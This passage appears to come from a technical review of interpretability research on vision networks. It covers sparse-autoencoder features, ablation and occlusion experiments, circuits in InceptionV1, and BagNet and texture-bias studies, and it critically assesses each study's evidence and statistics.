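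Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK SAEs on birds, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 features, while the edit score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the two scores were almost unrelated across SAEs when groups of features could represent a concept, and negatively related when only single features could. Klotz and colleagues say that the two kinds of evidence largely agree, but that seems overstated for COCO. They recommend medium-sized dictionaries.

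All the SAEs scored well below a classifier trained on the labels, so the image summaries contained more information about the attributes than the SAEs picked out. Because the SAEs worked on whole-image summaries, a feature that responds correctly when a bird's belly changes still can't show where the belly is.

### Features during training

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (August 2026), Järve, Khajuria and colleagues followed SAE features as a small 12-layer transformer learned to classify ImageNet. They trained separate SAEs for different layers and stages of training. To decide whether two features were the same, they ranked a large set of images by how strongly each feature responded, and counted the features as related if the rankings were similar.

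Features became more specialised as training went on. After one pass through the training images, 70 of 825 features (8%) responded mainly to one class. After 300 passes, 461 of 1,406 (33%) did. Some features also moved to a different layer, mostly early in training and usually closer to the input.

Järve and colleagues found that features in deeper layers settled sooner than those in shallower ones, counting a feature as settled when it stayed at about the same depth. Zeiler and Fergus had reported the opposite order for a convolutional network, but they looked at whether the pattern that excited a unit had stopped changing, so the findings don't contradict each other.

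Järve and colleagues used no part labels, and their SAEs worked on a single summary of each image, so a feature specific to one dog breed could depend on the ears, the coat or the whole animal. Their results suggest when features become tied to classes, but not whether or when the transformer develops part detectors.

### Scores that disagree

In a study that appeared in September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs on patches and compared the common measures of SAE quality. They covered all 27 combinations of three types of SAE, three vision transformers and three image collections.

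Their main new measure uses a language model. A program first describes in words each square of a 4 by 4 grid laid over a picture. The language model is given the descriptions for five pictures that excite a feature strongly, together with the feature's strength in each square, and generates a guess at what the feature detects. It then uses that guess to predict the feature's strengths in ten other pictures, five of which excite the feature strongly. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on the descriptions.

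As a check on the measure, 16 people did a similar task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 pictures, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, and two features is a small sample when each dictionary has 12,288. The language model did better than the average person on both features. The results support using the measure but don't show how well it works for parts or for patterns without a name.

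Across the 27 cases, most measures were at most moderately correlated. Every SAE reconstructed the transformer's values well, explaining at least 89% of their variation, but the average language-model scores were low, ranging from 0.02 to 0.43. The sharpest conflict was between two measures of the dictionary, the out-of-distribution (OOD) score and coherence. The OOD score measures how far the dictionary's entries are from the values of any real patch, and coherence is the highest similarity between any two entries. Lower is better for both. Chiaburu and colleagues expected the two to rise and fall together, but their correlation was strongly negative. The standard SAEs had the worst OOD score and the best coherence in all nine combinations of transformer and image collection.

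The language-model score also showed no clear correlation with the monosemanticity score, which is meant to measure the similarity of the images that excite a feature. One type of SAE, MP-SAE, had the highest language-model score in six of the nine combinations but the lowest monosemanticity score in all nine.

Some of this disagreement may come from the formulas. As Chiaburu and colleagues write it, the monosemanticity score averages over all pairs of images in the collection, including pairs that don't activate the feature. A feature that responds at full strength to 10 nearly identical images out of 1,000, and to nothing else, scores about 0.0001, even though the feature is highly selective. A feature that responds strongly to almost every image scores close to the collection's average similarity. The MP-SAEs used about 100 features per patch and the standard SAEs about 6,000, so the formula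 strongly favours the standard ones.

Other measures have similar problems. Connectivity, the share of feature pairs that are ever active in the same image, was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 cases, so it could hardly correlate with anything. Each dictionary has about 75 million pairs of entries, and a single near-duplicate is enough to push coherence close to 1.

Chiaburu and colleagues are right that no single measure can establish that SAE features are interpretable. But their results don't show that every measure is equally poor, or that SAEs in general are hard to interpret. The standard SAEs they tested were barely sparse, using about half of their features for every patch, whereas the best SAE in Beattie and colleagues' ADE20K test used 64 out of 16,384.

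### The network's features or the SAE's

When an SAE feature matches an outlined fin, the network's activations must contain information about fins in a form that one dictionary entry can pick out. The match is stronger evidence than a classifier trained to find fins would give, because the SAE found the feature without labels. It doesn't show that the network itself treats "fin" as a unit, because the SAE's training also shapes the dictionary.

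The sparsity penalty can make an SAE merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents heads and necks in two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, and the two nearly always appear together in the SAE's training images. With a separate entry for each, the penalty is 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The SAE will therefore tend to learn "head and neck" as one feature, even if the network responds differently to a head without a neck.

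A larger dictionary might also make a network's features appear more specialised. Järve and colleagues found that deep-layer features responded to many classes when the network learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but to few when it learned ten broad ones. They suggest this may be because their SAEs had only 960 features, too few to give every ImageNet class its own. The choice of images also affects which parts are found. Rare fish parts were harder to recover, and a part's absence from the dictionary doesn't mean that the network lacks information about it. Beattie and colleagues also acknowledge that SAE features can be unstable, and other researchers have reported that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features.

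As a control, Klotz and colleagues applied an untrained SAE to a trained vision network. This shows that training the SAE matters, but testing whether the network's training matters would require training an SAE on a network with random weights. Such a network still preserves much of the picture, as Nie and colleagues showed with their tabby cat, and an SAE might find recurring colours and shapes in its activations. A fish's eye is dark, round and in roughly the same place on every fish, so it could get its own dictionary entry even if the network had never learned anything about fish.

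## Removing units and covering parts

A label such as "wheel detector" describes when a unit is active, but not whether removing the unit would change the classifier's answer. Suppose units A, B and C all respond equally well to wheels, but a network's bicycle score is twice the larger of A and B, and C has no effect on it. The galleries, IoU and average precision of the three units would look the same. If each unit has the value 1 in a photograph, the score is 2. Setting C to zero leaves the score at 2, and so does setting only A to zero, because B still supplies the same information. The score falls to 0 only when both A and B are set to zero.

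*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) identifies two units that both help a small handwritten-digit network recognise the digit six. Removing either one did little harm, but removing both made the network misclassify a large share of the sixes.

An intervention changes one thing, leaves the rest alone and measures what happens to the output. Researchers have intervened on networks by removing units (ablation), and on pictures by covering a part. Covering a wheel tests whether wheels matter to the network's answer, whichever units carry the information. Concluding that a network uses a wheel detector to recognise bicycles requires results from both kinds of intervention and evidence that the unit detects wheels.

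### A grey square over the picture

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activity of the layer-5 unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the strongest unit responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the unit's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network classified the picture as "tennis ball" instead.

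In a picture of a car, the strongest unit responded to the lettering, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. In a third picture, of people with a dog, the strongest unit responded to the people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog.

This can happen because a unit's influence depends on both its activity and the weights that follow it. In the simplest case, a unit with an output of 10 and a weight of 0.1 adds 1 to the class score, while a unit with an output of 3 and a weight of 2 adds 6. So the most active unit may not be the one that most affects the network's answer.

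Three pictures can show that the two sometimes differ, but not how often. The experiment also measured probabilities, and the probability of one class can fall because the score for another rises. In the Pomeranian picture, covering the face may have lowered the score for the dog, raised the score for the ball, or both. Later researchers replaced the sliding square with masks whose shape a program optimises.

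### The same part in five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also tested their suggestion that a convolutional network implicitly matches the left eye in one picture with the left eye in another. They masked the same part, such as the left eye, in five randomly chosen pictures of dogs facing the camera, then checked whether the mask changed the network's features in the same direction in every picture.

For each dog, Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the masked picture's feature values from the original ones and kept only the signs of the differences, not their sizes. If masking the eye gives the signs (+, +, −, 0) for four features in one dog and (+, +, +, 0) in another, the two lists disagree in one place out of four. The researchers compared the lists this way for all pairs of dogs. A low score means few disagreements, so the mask had a consistent effect.

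| Masked region | Disagreement in layer 5 | Disagreement in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random regions | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, masking an eye or the nose had a more consistent effect than masking random regions of the dog. By layer 7, this difference had almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

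Five dogs make only ten pairs, and each dog appears in four of them, so the comparisons are far from independent. In layer 5, the range for the random regions overlaps the range for the nose but not those for the eyes. At most, the numbers suggest that layer 5 responds similarly to the eyes of dogs photographed from the front, and they don't show whether the same is true of dogs in profile or of wheels.

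Position could also explain part of the result. Layer 5 has a separate value for each unit at each place in the picture. In frontal portraits the left eyes lie in roughly the same place, so masking them alters roughly the same values, whether or not the network recognises eyes. Random regions may lie in different places and so alter different values. The smaller gap in layer 7 fits this explanation, because that layer has no grid of positions. A better control would mask the same patch in every dog, choosing one that isn't a distinct part, such as a piece of cheek.

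### Nine units out of 256

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer to zero in turn. For each of 16 object classes, they measured the average fall in the class score over all pictures of that class. They counted a unit as important for a class if the fall was more than twice the standard deviation of the falls for all 256 units.

By this rule, an average of nine units were important for each class, and seven were important for cars. Across the 16 classes, 105 different units were important for at least one. These counts depend partly on the rule itself, because about six of the 256 units would pass even if the falls were random noise with a bell-shaped distribution around zero.

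Removing the important units together gives firmer evidence. With all units present, the average class score was 69.2. Zeroing the nine or so important units lowered it by 48.6, or about 5.4 points per unit. Zeroing the other 247 or so lowered it by only 28.8, or about 0.12 points per unit. The two drops add up to more than the original score, so the two groups' contributions aren't additive.

Annotators had labelled each unit by looking at the images that activated it most strongly. By these labels, about 40% of the important units responded to a semantic part, compared with 7% of all units. Another 30% of the important units responded to something else, mostly pieces of parts or several parts together, and 4% responded to background. The annotators had found nothing consistent for 18% of the important units, compared with 78% of all units. Most of the important units for cats responded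 to parts of the head, while those for horses tended to respond to the body, including the legs.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the network uses semantic parts as powerful cues. The numbers support this, but some of the gap between 40% and 7% may reflect how active the units are rather than whether they respond to parts. If a unit hardly responds to horses, its gallery will contain ten miscellaneous horse pictures that activate it only weakly. The annotators will find no theme in them, and removing the unit will hardly change the horse score. Comparing the important units with others that are equally active on the same class would remove this problem.

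Only about four of the roughly 18 part-like units for each class were important. Removing any one of the others made little difference. They may be redundant, like A and B in the earlier example, or the later layers may make little use of them, as with C. Zeroing one unit at a time can't show which explanation is right.

### Blacking out the parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also covered each of the 105 parts in the images. They used the outlines in PASCAL-Part to replace all of a part's pixels with the average colour of the training images, then measured how far the class score fell.

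The same kind of part can matter a lot for one object and little for another. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses. For bicycles, the wheel was the only part that mattered much, and the important units for bicycles also responded to it. The torso was important for horses and cows but less so for cats and dogs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that photographs of pets are often close-ups that leave out the body, and that dogs' torsos vary more between breeds than horses' do.

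They then compared each part's effect on the class score with how well the network's units detected it. The correlation was 0.65, from which they conclude that parts useful for recognition emerge much more than others. But a part's effect on the score correlated even more strongly with its size relative to the object, at 0.87. Larger parts were also easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.7.

Size could produce the first correlation on its own. Blacking out a torso removes more of the picture than blacking out an ear, and the overlap test for detections is more forgiving of large boxes. Partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities are related once the linear effect of a third has been removed. With d for a part's effect on the score, a for its average precision and s for its size, it is

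(r_da − r_ds × r_as) / √((1 − r_ds²)(1 − r_as²)).

This gives (0.65 − 0.87 × 0.7) / √(0.243 × 0.51), or about 0.12. With only 105 parts, a correlation that small is hard to tell from zero. Because 0.7 is rounded, the true result could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.23, but size accounts for most of the 0.65 across that whole range.

A part's appearance may still matter, since bicycle wheels and people's heads had high detection scores although they are only moderately large. But the overall correlation is weak evidence that usefulness, rather than size, determines which parts emerge. Covering an equally large patch elsewhere on the same object would test this more directly.

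### One class or all classes

In 2018, two groups seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether units with a clear preference matter more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its preferred class and μ_rest is its average response to all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0. They then removed units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's error over the whole test set.

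Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Selectivity and importance were unrelated in the later layers. Selective units were also no more important in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues therefore warn that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images for them, may be misleading.

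They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the five most accurate on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five least accurate. If good networks spread their information over many units, removing a single unit will often understate how much the network relies on that information.

Class selectivity is a poor measure of whether a unit detects parts. If four out of ten classes have wheels, a perfect wheel detector could have an average response of 1 to those four and 0 to the others. Its μ_rest, the mean response to every class except the top one, would be 3/9, so its selectivity would be only 0.5. A detector for something found in a single class, such as a zebra's stripes, would score 1. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features, so their result may not apply to part detectors.

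Measuring error over all classes can also hide a large effect on a few of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and removed a layer-5 unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over 365 classes, a 23-point fall in one class lowers accuracy by only 0.06 points.

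Removing a wheel unit from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet had a similar effect, and the three classes whose accuracy fell most were ones in which wheels are an important part. For more than half of the units in layer 5 of the scene network, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points. Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates these losses, since some classes will get worse by chance and a few even improved. Chance is a less plausible explanation when the classes that get worse are the ones we would expect from the images that activate the unit most strongly.

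Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity doesn't identify the units that matter most for overall accuracy, but found that it does help predict how much removing a unit harms the most affected class. How closely a unit matches a labelled visual concept was a weaker predictor of this harm, apparently because units for concepts such as beds contribute to many classes.

Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes. They measured performance with balanced accuracy, the average of the network's accuracy on one class and its accuracy on everything else. A network that never labels an image "ski resort" scores 50% for that class, the average of 0% on ski resorts and 100% on all other scenes.

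The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four out of 512 reduced balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, although accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. With those 20 units alone, the network still reached 77.7% for ski resorts. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on new ones, so they weren't selecting units that happened to matter for the test images.

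The four studies answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Units removed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues | About 9 of 256, chosen for each class | Score of the class | Falls by 48.6 from 69.2 |
| Morcos and colleagues | One at a time | Error over all classes | Class selectivity doesn't predict the damage |
| Zhou and colleagues | One at a time | Accuracy for the worst-affected class | Falls by over 10 points for more than half of layer-5 units |
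| Bau and colleagues | 20 of 512, chosen for each class | Balanced accuracy for the class | Falls to 53.0% on average |

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains that removing a unit can only test whether a trained network relies on it, not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. Their experiments, which *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also describes, show that networks don't need class selectivity and sometimes do better with less of it. Likewise, even if an AlexNet depends on its wheel units, that doesn't prove that every good bicycle classifier must have some.

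### Reading the weights between units

Ablation measures how much a unit matters but doesn't show what the network does with its output. To find that out, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the weights that connect units in neighbouring layers of InceptionV1. They call a group of connected features a circuit.

In a convolutional network, the weights from an earlier unit to a later one form a small grid, for example 5 by 5. Where a weight is positive, the earlier unit's activity at that position excites the later unit, and where it is negative, that activity inhibits the later unit. In one example, the weights from an early curve detector to a more advanced one are strongly positive along the shape of a curve, so the later unit responds when the earlier one detects pieces of a curve in the right places.

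They read a car detector in the same way. Window units excite it in the upper part of the grid, and wheel units excite it in the lower part. As an invented example, suppose the grid has only two positions, with window weights of +2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and wheel weights of −1 at the top and +2 at the bottom. A window above a wheel gives 2 + 2 = 4. A wheel above a window gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. The car detector therefore responds to how the parts are arranged, not just to whether they are present.

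This is the most direct evidence that a network builds an object detector out of part detectors. The resulting detector resembles the deformable part models of the 2000s, except that nobody designed the network to have separate parts with preferred positions. The weights are also the same for every picture, whereas an ablation result depends on which pictures are tested.

But a large weight from a unit that is rarely active may have little effect in practice. The interpretation also depends on having named the units correctly, since the weights make sense only if we understand the neurons, as Olah says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. If the "wheel" unit also responds to plates, the same weights mean that plates excite the car detector. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two polysemantic units with five meanings each could have 25 interpretations.

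They also simplify the network slightly. Where two convolutions follow each other, they multiply the weights together and ignore the ReLU between them, and they focus on the strongest connections rather than the many weaker ones. For curve detectors, they checked their interpretation by setting the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred, and the new units behaved much like the originals. They call their general claims about circuits speculative. A few well-understood circuits don't establish that most object detectors work this way. Removing the wheel inputs would still be the way to measure how much the car detector depends on them.

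### Testing features in transformers

Research on vision transformers has mostly intervened on SAE features instead of single channels. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that setting the most active SAE features to zero, or reversing their sign, sharply reduced the accuracy of a ViT-B/32. These features clearly carry information about the class. But removing the largest components of almost any description of an image would probably reduce accuracy, so the result doesn't show that features with a particular meaning matter.

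*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* connects SAE features across layers to form circuits. To estimate how much an earlier feature affects the class score through a later one, it multiplies the earlier feature's deviation from its median by two gradients, that of the later feature with respect to the earlier one and that of the score with respect to the later one. In one circuit, a late feature for "freight car" depended on earlier features for a container, a wheel and graffiti.

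The researchers then removed the graffiti feature, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti and the network had come to treat it as a sign of the class. They did the same for misleading features in six other classes. Removing these features made the network better at telling real members of the classes from pictures containing only the misleading feature. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.9% to 84.8%. This confirms that the transformer used the removed features. The researchers did not remove the wheel feature, so the evidence for its role is still the gradient estimate.

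Other tests identify what in a picture activates a feature. Because attention moves information between patches, the cause can lie outside the patch where the feature is active, and cropping the image to that patch can hide it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations of SAE features in a CLIP transformer back to the image patches that contributed to them. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. Its activity there came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature responded only when a frowning face was also present.

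The patch-ranking method was tested by adding patches of the original image to a blank one, starting with the highest-ranked. The feature's activity recovered much faster this way than when the patches where the feature had been most active were added first. The method did slightly better than that alternative even for features whose activity lay on the relevant object.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features whose active patches didn't match their causes were rare before layer 9, but made up about 14% of those in layer 22. A map of a feature's activity is therefore often a reasonable guide to its cause, but the map alone isn't enough to identify the exceptions.

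Some features are active everywhere except on the object they depend on. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of 32,000 SAE features in DINOv2, calls these "elsewhere" features. A heat map of one would highlight the background, although the feature indicates that an object is present.

Active patches can also be in the right place without showing which property of the place matters. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed a feature's strength inside a transformer and used a decoder to turn the altered values back into an image. They added

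(γ − 1) z w

to the values for each selected patch, where z is the feature's strength there, w is its direction in the SAE's decoder, and γ sets the new strength. With γ = 0 the feature disappears, and with γ = 2 it doubles. One feature's strongest images showed birds with pale tails, but many of the birds were also flying or had prominent tails. Increasing the feature made the tail in the reconstructed image whiter, which suggests that it represents the colour.

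Such reconstructions helped slightly in a prediction test. A language model saw photographs that activated a feature strongly and others that activated it weakly, then had to decide which of two new photographs activated it more. Adding reconstructions raised the model's accuracy in seven of eight combinations of network and image collection. For DINOv3 features, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.8% on bird photographs from NABirds but fell from 76.9% to 76.2% on ImageNet.

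The interventions changed the target feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time for features of single patches, and 87.0% of the time for features of the image summary, which Gu and colleagues altered through patch features. Like the image generators used for activation maximisation, the decoder may add details that the feature doesn't represent, such as those that usually accompany a white tail.

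### Inputs outside the training conditions

One objection to all these interventions is that they put the network in a situation it wasn't trained for. A photograph with a grey square in it, for example, is unlike the photographs in ImageNet. If the probability of "car" falls when the square covers the wheel, the cause may be the missing wheel or the square itself, whose edges can activate other units.

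Blacking out a part leaves its outline visible, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that the outline may still help the network. A blacked-out wheel leaves a flat disc between the fork and the ground, which strongly suggests a wheel. The fall in the score could therefore understate the wheel's importance, but it could also overstate it, because the strangeness of the picture may itself lower the score. Editing a picture so that it still looks natural, as Klotz and colleagues did with the markings of birds, avoids the flat patch but may alter other details. A simpler control is to cover an area of the same size and shape that doesn't contain the part.

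Zeroing a unit seems less unnatural, at least after a ReLU, where zero is a normal value that means the unit's pattern is absent. Morcos and colleagues found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixing units at their average values did considerably more damage than zeroing them. A possible reason is that the average can be an unusual value for a unit. For example, a unit that is at 0 for 90% of pictures and at 5 for the rest has an average of 0.5, a value it never takes.

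Transformer channels can usually be positive or negative, so zero has no special meaning for them. SAE features are different because most are inactive most of the time. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* replaces features with their median instead of zero, but the median is also zero for any feature that is active in fewer than half of the cases.

Setting a unit to zero may create an unusual combination of activations, even when each value is normal on its own. For example, if the wheel unit is zeroed for a photograph of a bicycle while the units for tyres and spokes stay active, the result is a pattern that real photographs may never produce. If the score falls, the cause could be the loss of information about wheels or a general disruption of the later layers.

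Some ablation results help to separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten most important units for a scene class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40%, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for ski resorts, the network could barely recognise ski resorts, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. General disruption would have harmed other classes too. Keeping only those 20 units is a much more unnatural change than removing them, yet it did little harm to the recognition of ski resorts.

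The objection is stronger when researchers push a feature far beyond its usual range. To increase a feature of the image summary, Gu and colleagues first moved the patch values directly along the gradient. Once the change exceeded 1% of the total size of those values, the reconstructed image began to collapse and the target feature's response weakened. A direction built from SAE features kept working up to changes of about 20%. Tests that start from a blank image, like those of Han and colleagues, also use pictures unlike the training data, so a feature may respond differently to a few patches on an empty background than to the same patches in a full scene.

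## Recurrent patterns that are not object parts

If covering a wheel lowers a network's score for "bicycle", the network uses something in that region, but not necessarily the whole wheel. Some of AlexNet's most important units responded only to pieces of parts, and a classifier might rely entirely on such patterns. For example, thin bright lines beside a dark curve might appear in most pictures of bicycles and in few others. A network could then recognise bicycles by adding up the evidence from many patterns like this one, without representing a wheel or its position under the frame.

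### Adding up evidence from small patches

Before deep networks, many of the best image classifiers were bag-of-features models, which count small visual patterns in an image and ignore where they are. The name comes from a way of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a bag-of-features neural network called BagNet.

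A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 convolutions replaced by 1 by 1 convolutions, which don't enlarge the receptive field. Each value in the top layer therefore depends only on a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network computes 2,048 features for each square, and a linear classifier turns them into evidence for each class. The network then averages this evidence over all squares to get the class scores.

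Because of the averaging, a square contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the picture contains. Suppose each wheel adds 3 to the evidence for "bicycle" and a frame adds 2. A bicycle gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, and five loose wheels get 15. Brendel and Bethge use the same example and point out that the missing frame and saddle make no difference to such a model.

BagNets still classify ImageNet well. Their top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct class is among the five with the highest scores, was 87.6% with 33-pixel squares. With 17-pixel squares it was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's, although such a square covers only 0.6% of the picture. For 9-pixel squares, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. (Robert Geirhos also led the later study of how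 well a visualisation can predict a unit's responses.)

Brendel and Bethge could trace each score back to the squares exactly, so they looked for the squares with the most evidence for each class. Beaks were the main evidence for flamingos, and eyes and legs mattered for other animals. For the tench, a large fish, many of the strongest squares instead showed fingers against a greenish background, because ImageNet's photographs of tench often show someone holding up the fish. For "groom", the strongest squares showed where a suit meets a neck. A BagNet can therefore contain detectors for small parts, but it can't represent how distant parts are arranged.

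### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

A BagNet's accuracy shows that small patches are enough for most of ImageNet, but ordinary networks can use more than that. Brendel and Bethge found that the class scores of their three BagNets correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88, with larger patches giving higher correlations. The networks also tended to do badly on the same classes. These similarities are weak evidence of a shared method, because two classifiers that are usually right will often agree, and some classes are hard for any classifier.

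They also covered the 100 small squares, about 13% of the picture, that a BagNet marked as most important, and then ran ordinary networks on the result. When the 17-pixel BagNet chose the squares, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16 and 0.33 in DenseNet-169. When the best of four saliency methods, applied to the tested network itself, chose the squares, it fell to 0.16 and 0.42. BagNets and ordinary networks evidently use many of the same regions. But the test doesn't show whether ordinary networks ignore how those regions are arranged, because a network that requires an eye to be above a muzzle would also do badly with the eye covered.

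A more direct test is whether the evidence adds up. If f(x) is the class score for picture x, and δ_i is the change made by covering region i, a BagNet satisfies

f(x) − f(x + Σ δ_i) = Σ [f(x) − f(x + δ_i)],

as long as the covered regions are far enough apart. Covering them all together costs as much as the sum of the separate losses. A network that needs only one visible wheel would break this rule, since covering either wheel alone would cost nothing and covering both might cost 4.

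Brendel and Bethge covered about a quarter of each picture with spaced squares and measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation. For VGG-16, they found few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions, and covering small patches harmed them less, so the BagNet account describes them less accurately than it describes VGG-16. The correlation is also a lenient measure. It would be perfect even if covering all the squares together always had half the summed effect of covering each one separately, in which case the evidence wouldn't add up.

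### Scrambled pictures

If VGG-16 works like a BagNet, rearranging the patterns in a picture should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Brendel and Bethge rearranged them with texture synthesis instead of cutting up the pictures, because the network's receptive fields overlap and would cross the cuts. Texture synthesis produces a new image with the same values of Σ a_i a_j as the original. Olah and colleagues had used these sums to make their synthesised pictures differ. The sums don't record where a pattern occurs, so the new image can have the same patterns in different places.

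VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these scrambled pictures, while people found many of them very hard to recognise. This is good evidence that VGG-16 needs little information about the overall arrangement. The comparison with people is less fair, because the procedure preserves only statistics of the network's own units and so may remove information that people use but the network never did. The procedure doesn't work with ResNet or DenseNet, so the result may not hold for them.

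### The shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely more on texture than on shape when the two indicate different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then combined objects with textures using style transfer, which searches for an image that keeps the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another. One of the 1,280 resulting images has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant.

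Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed. The table leaves out the substantial share of answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

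These results challenged the usual account, in which networks recognise objects by building up increasingly complex shapes. They are weaker evidence about parts than about outlines, because of how Geirhos and colleagues defined texture. Their texture pictures for animals mostly showed skin or fur, but those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as many bottles for the "bottle" texture. A network that classifies this picture as a bottle may be responding to necks and caps, which are parts, yet the experiment would still count the result as a preference for texture.

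To find out whether the preference comes from the network's design or its training, they made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture has the style of a randomly chosen painting. The original texture no longer helps to identify the class, but the shape mostly survives. For a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures, 81% of the conflict answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ImageNet.

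The stylised pictures were much harder for networks limited to small patches. After training on them, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.0%, but BagNets reached only 48.9% with 33-pixel squares and 10.0% with 9-pixel ones. An ordinary convolutional network can evidently learn to combine information over longer distances when its training requires it. ImageNet mostly doesn't require this, which also explains why BagNets do so well on it.

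### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation of these conflicts. They point out that the transferred textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object, giving texture more space than shape. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A conflict also measures only which cue determines the answer when both are present, and a network may still depend heavily on the other cue.

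Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the accuracy of each participant group or network as a percentage of its accuracy on the original pictures.

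| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT (a ViT with another training method) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

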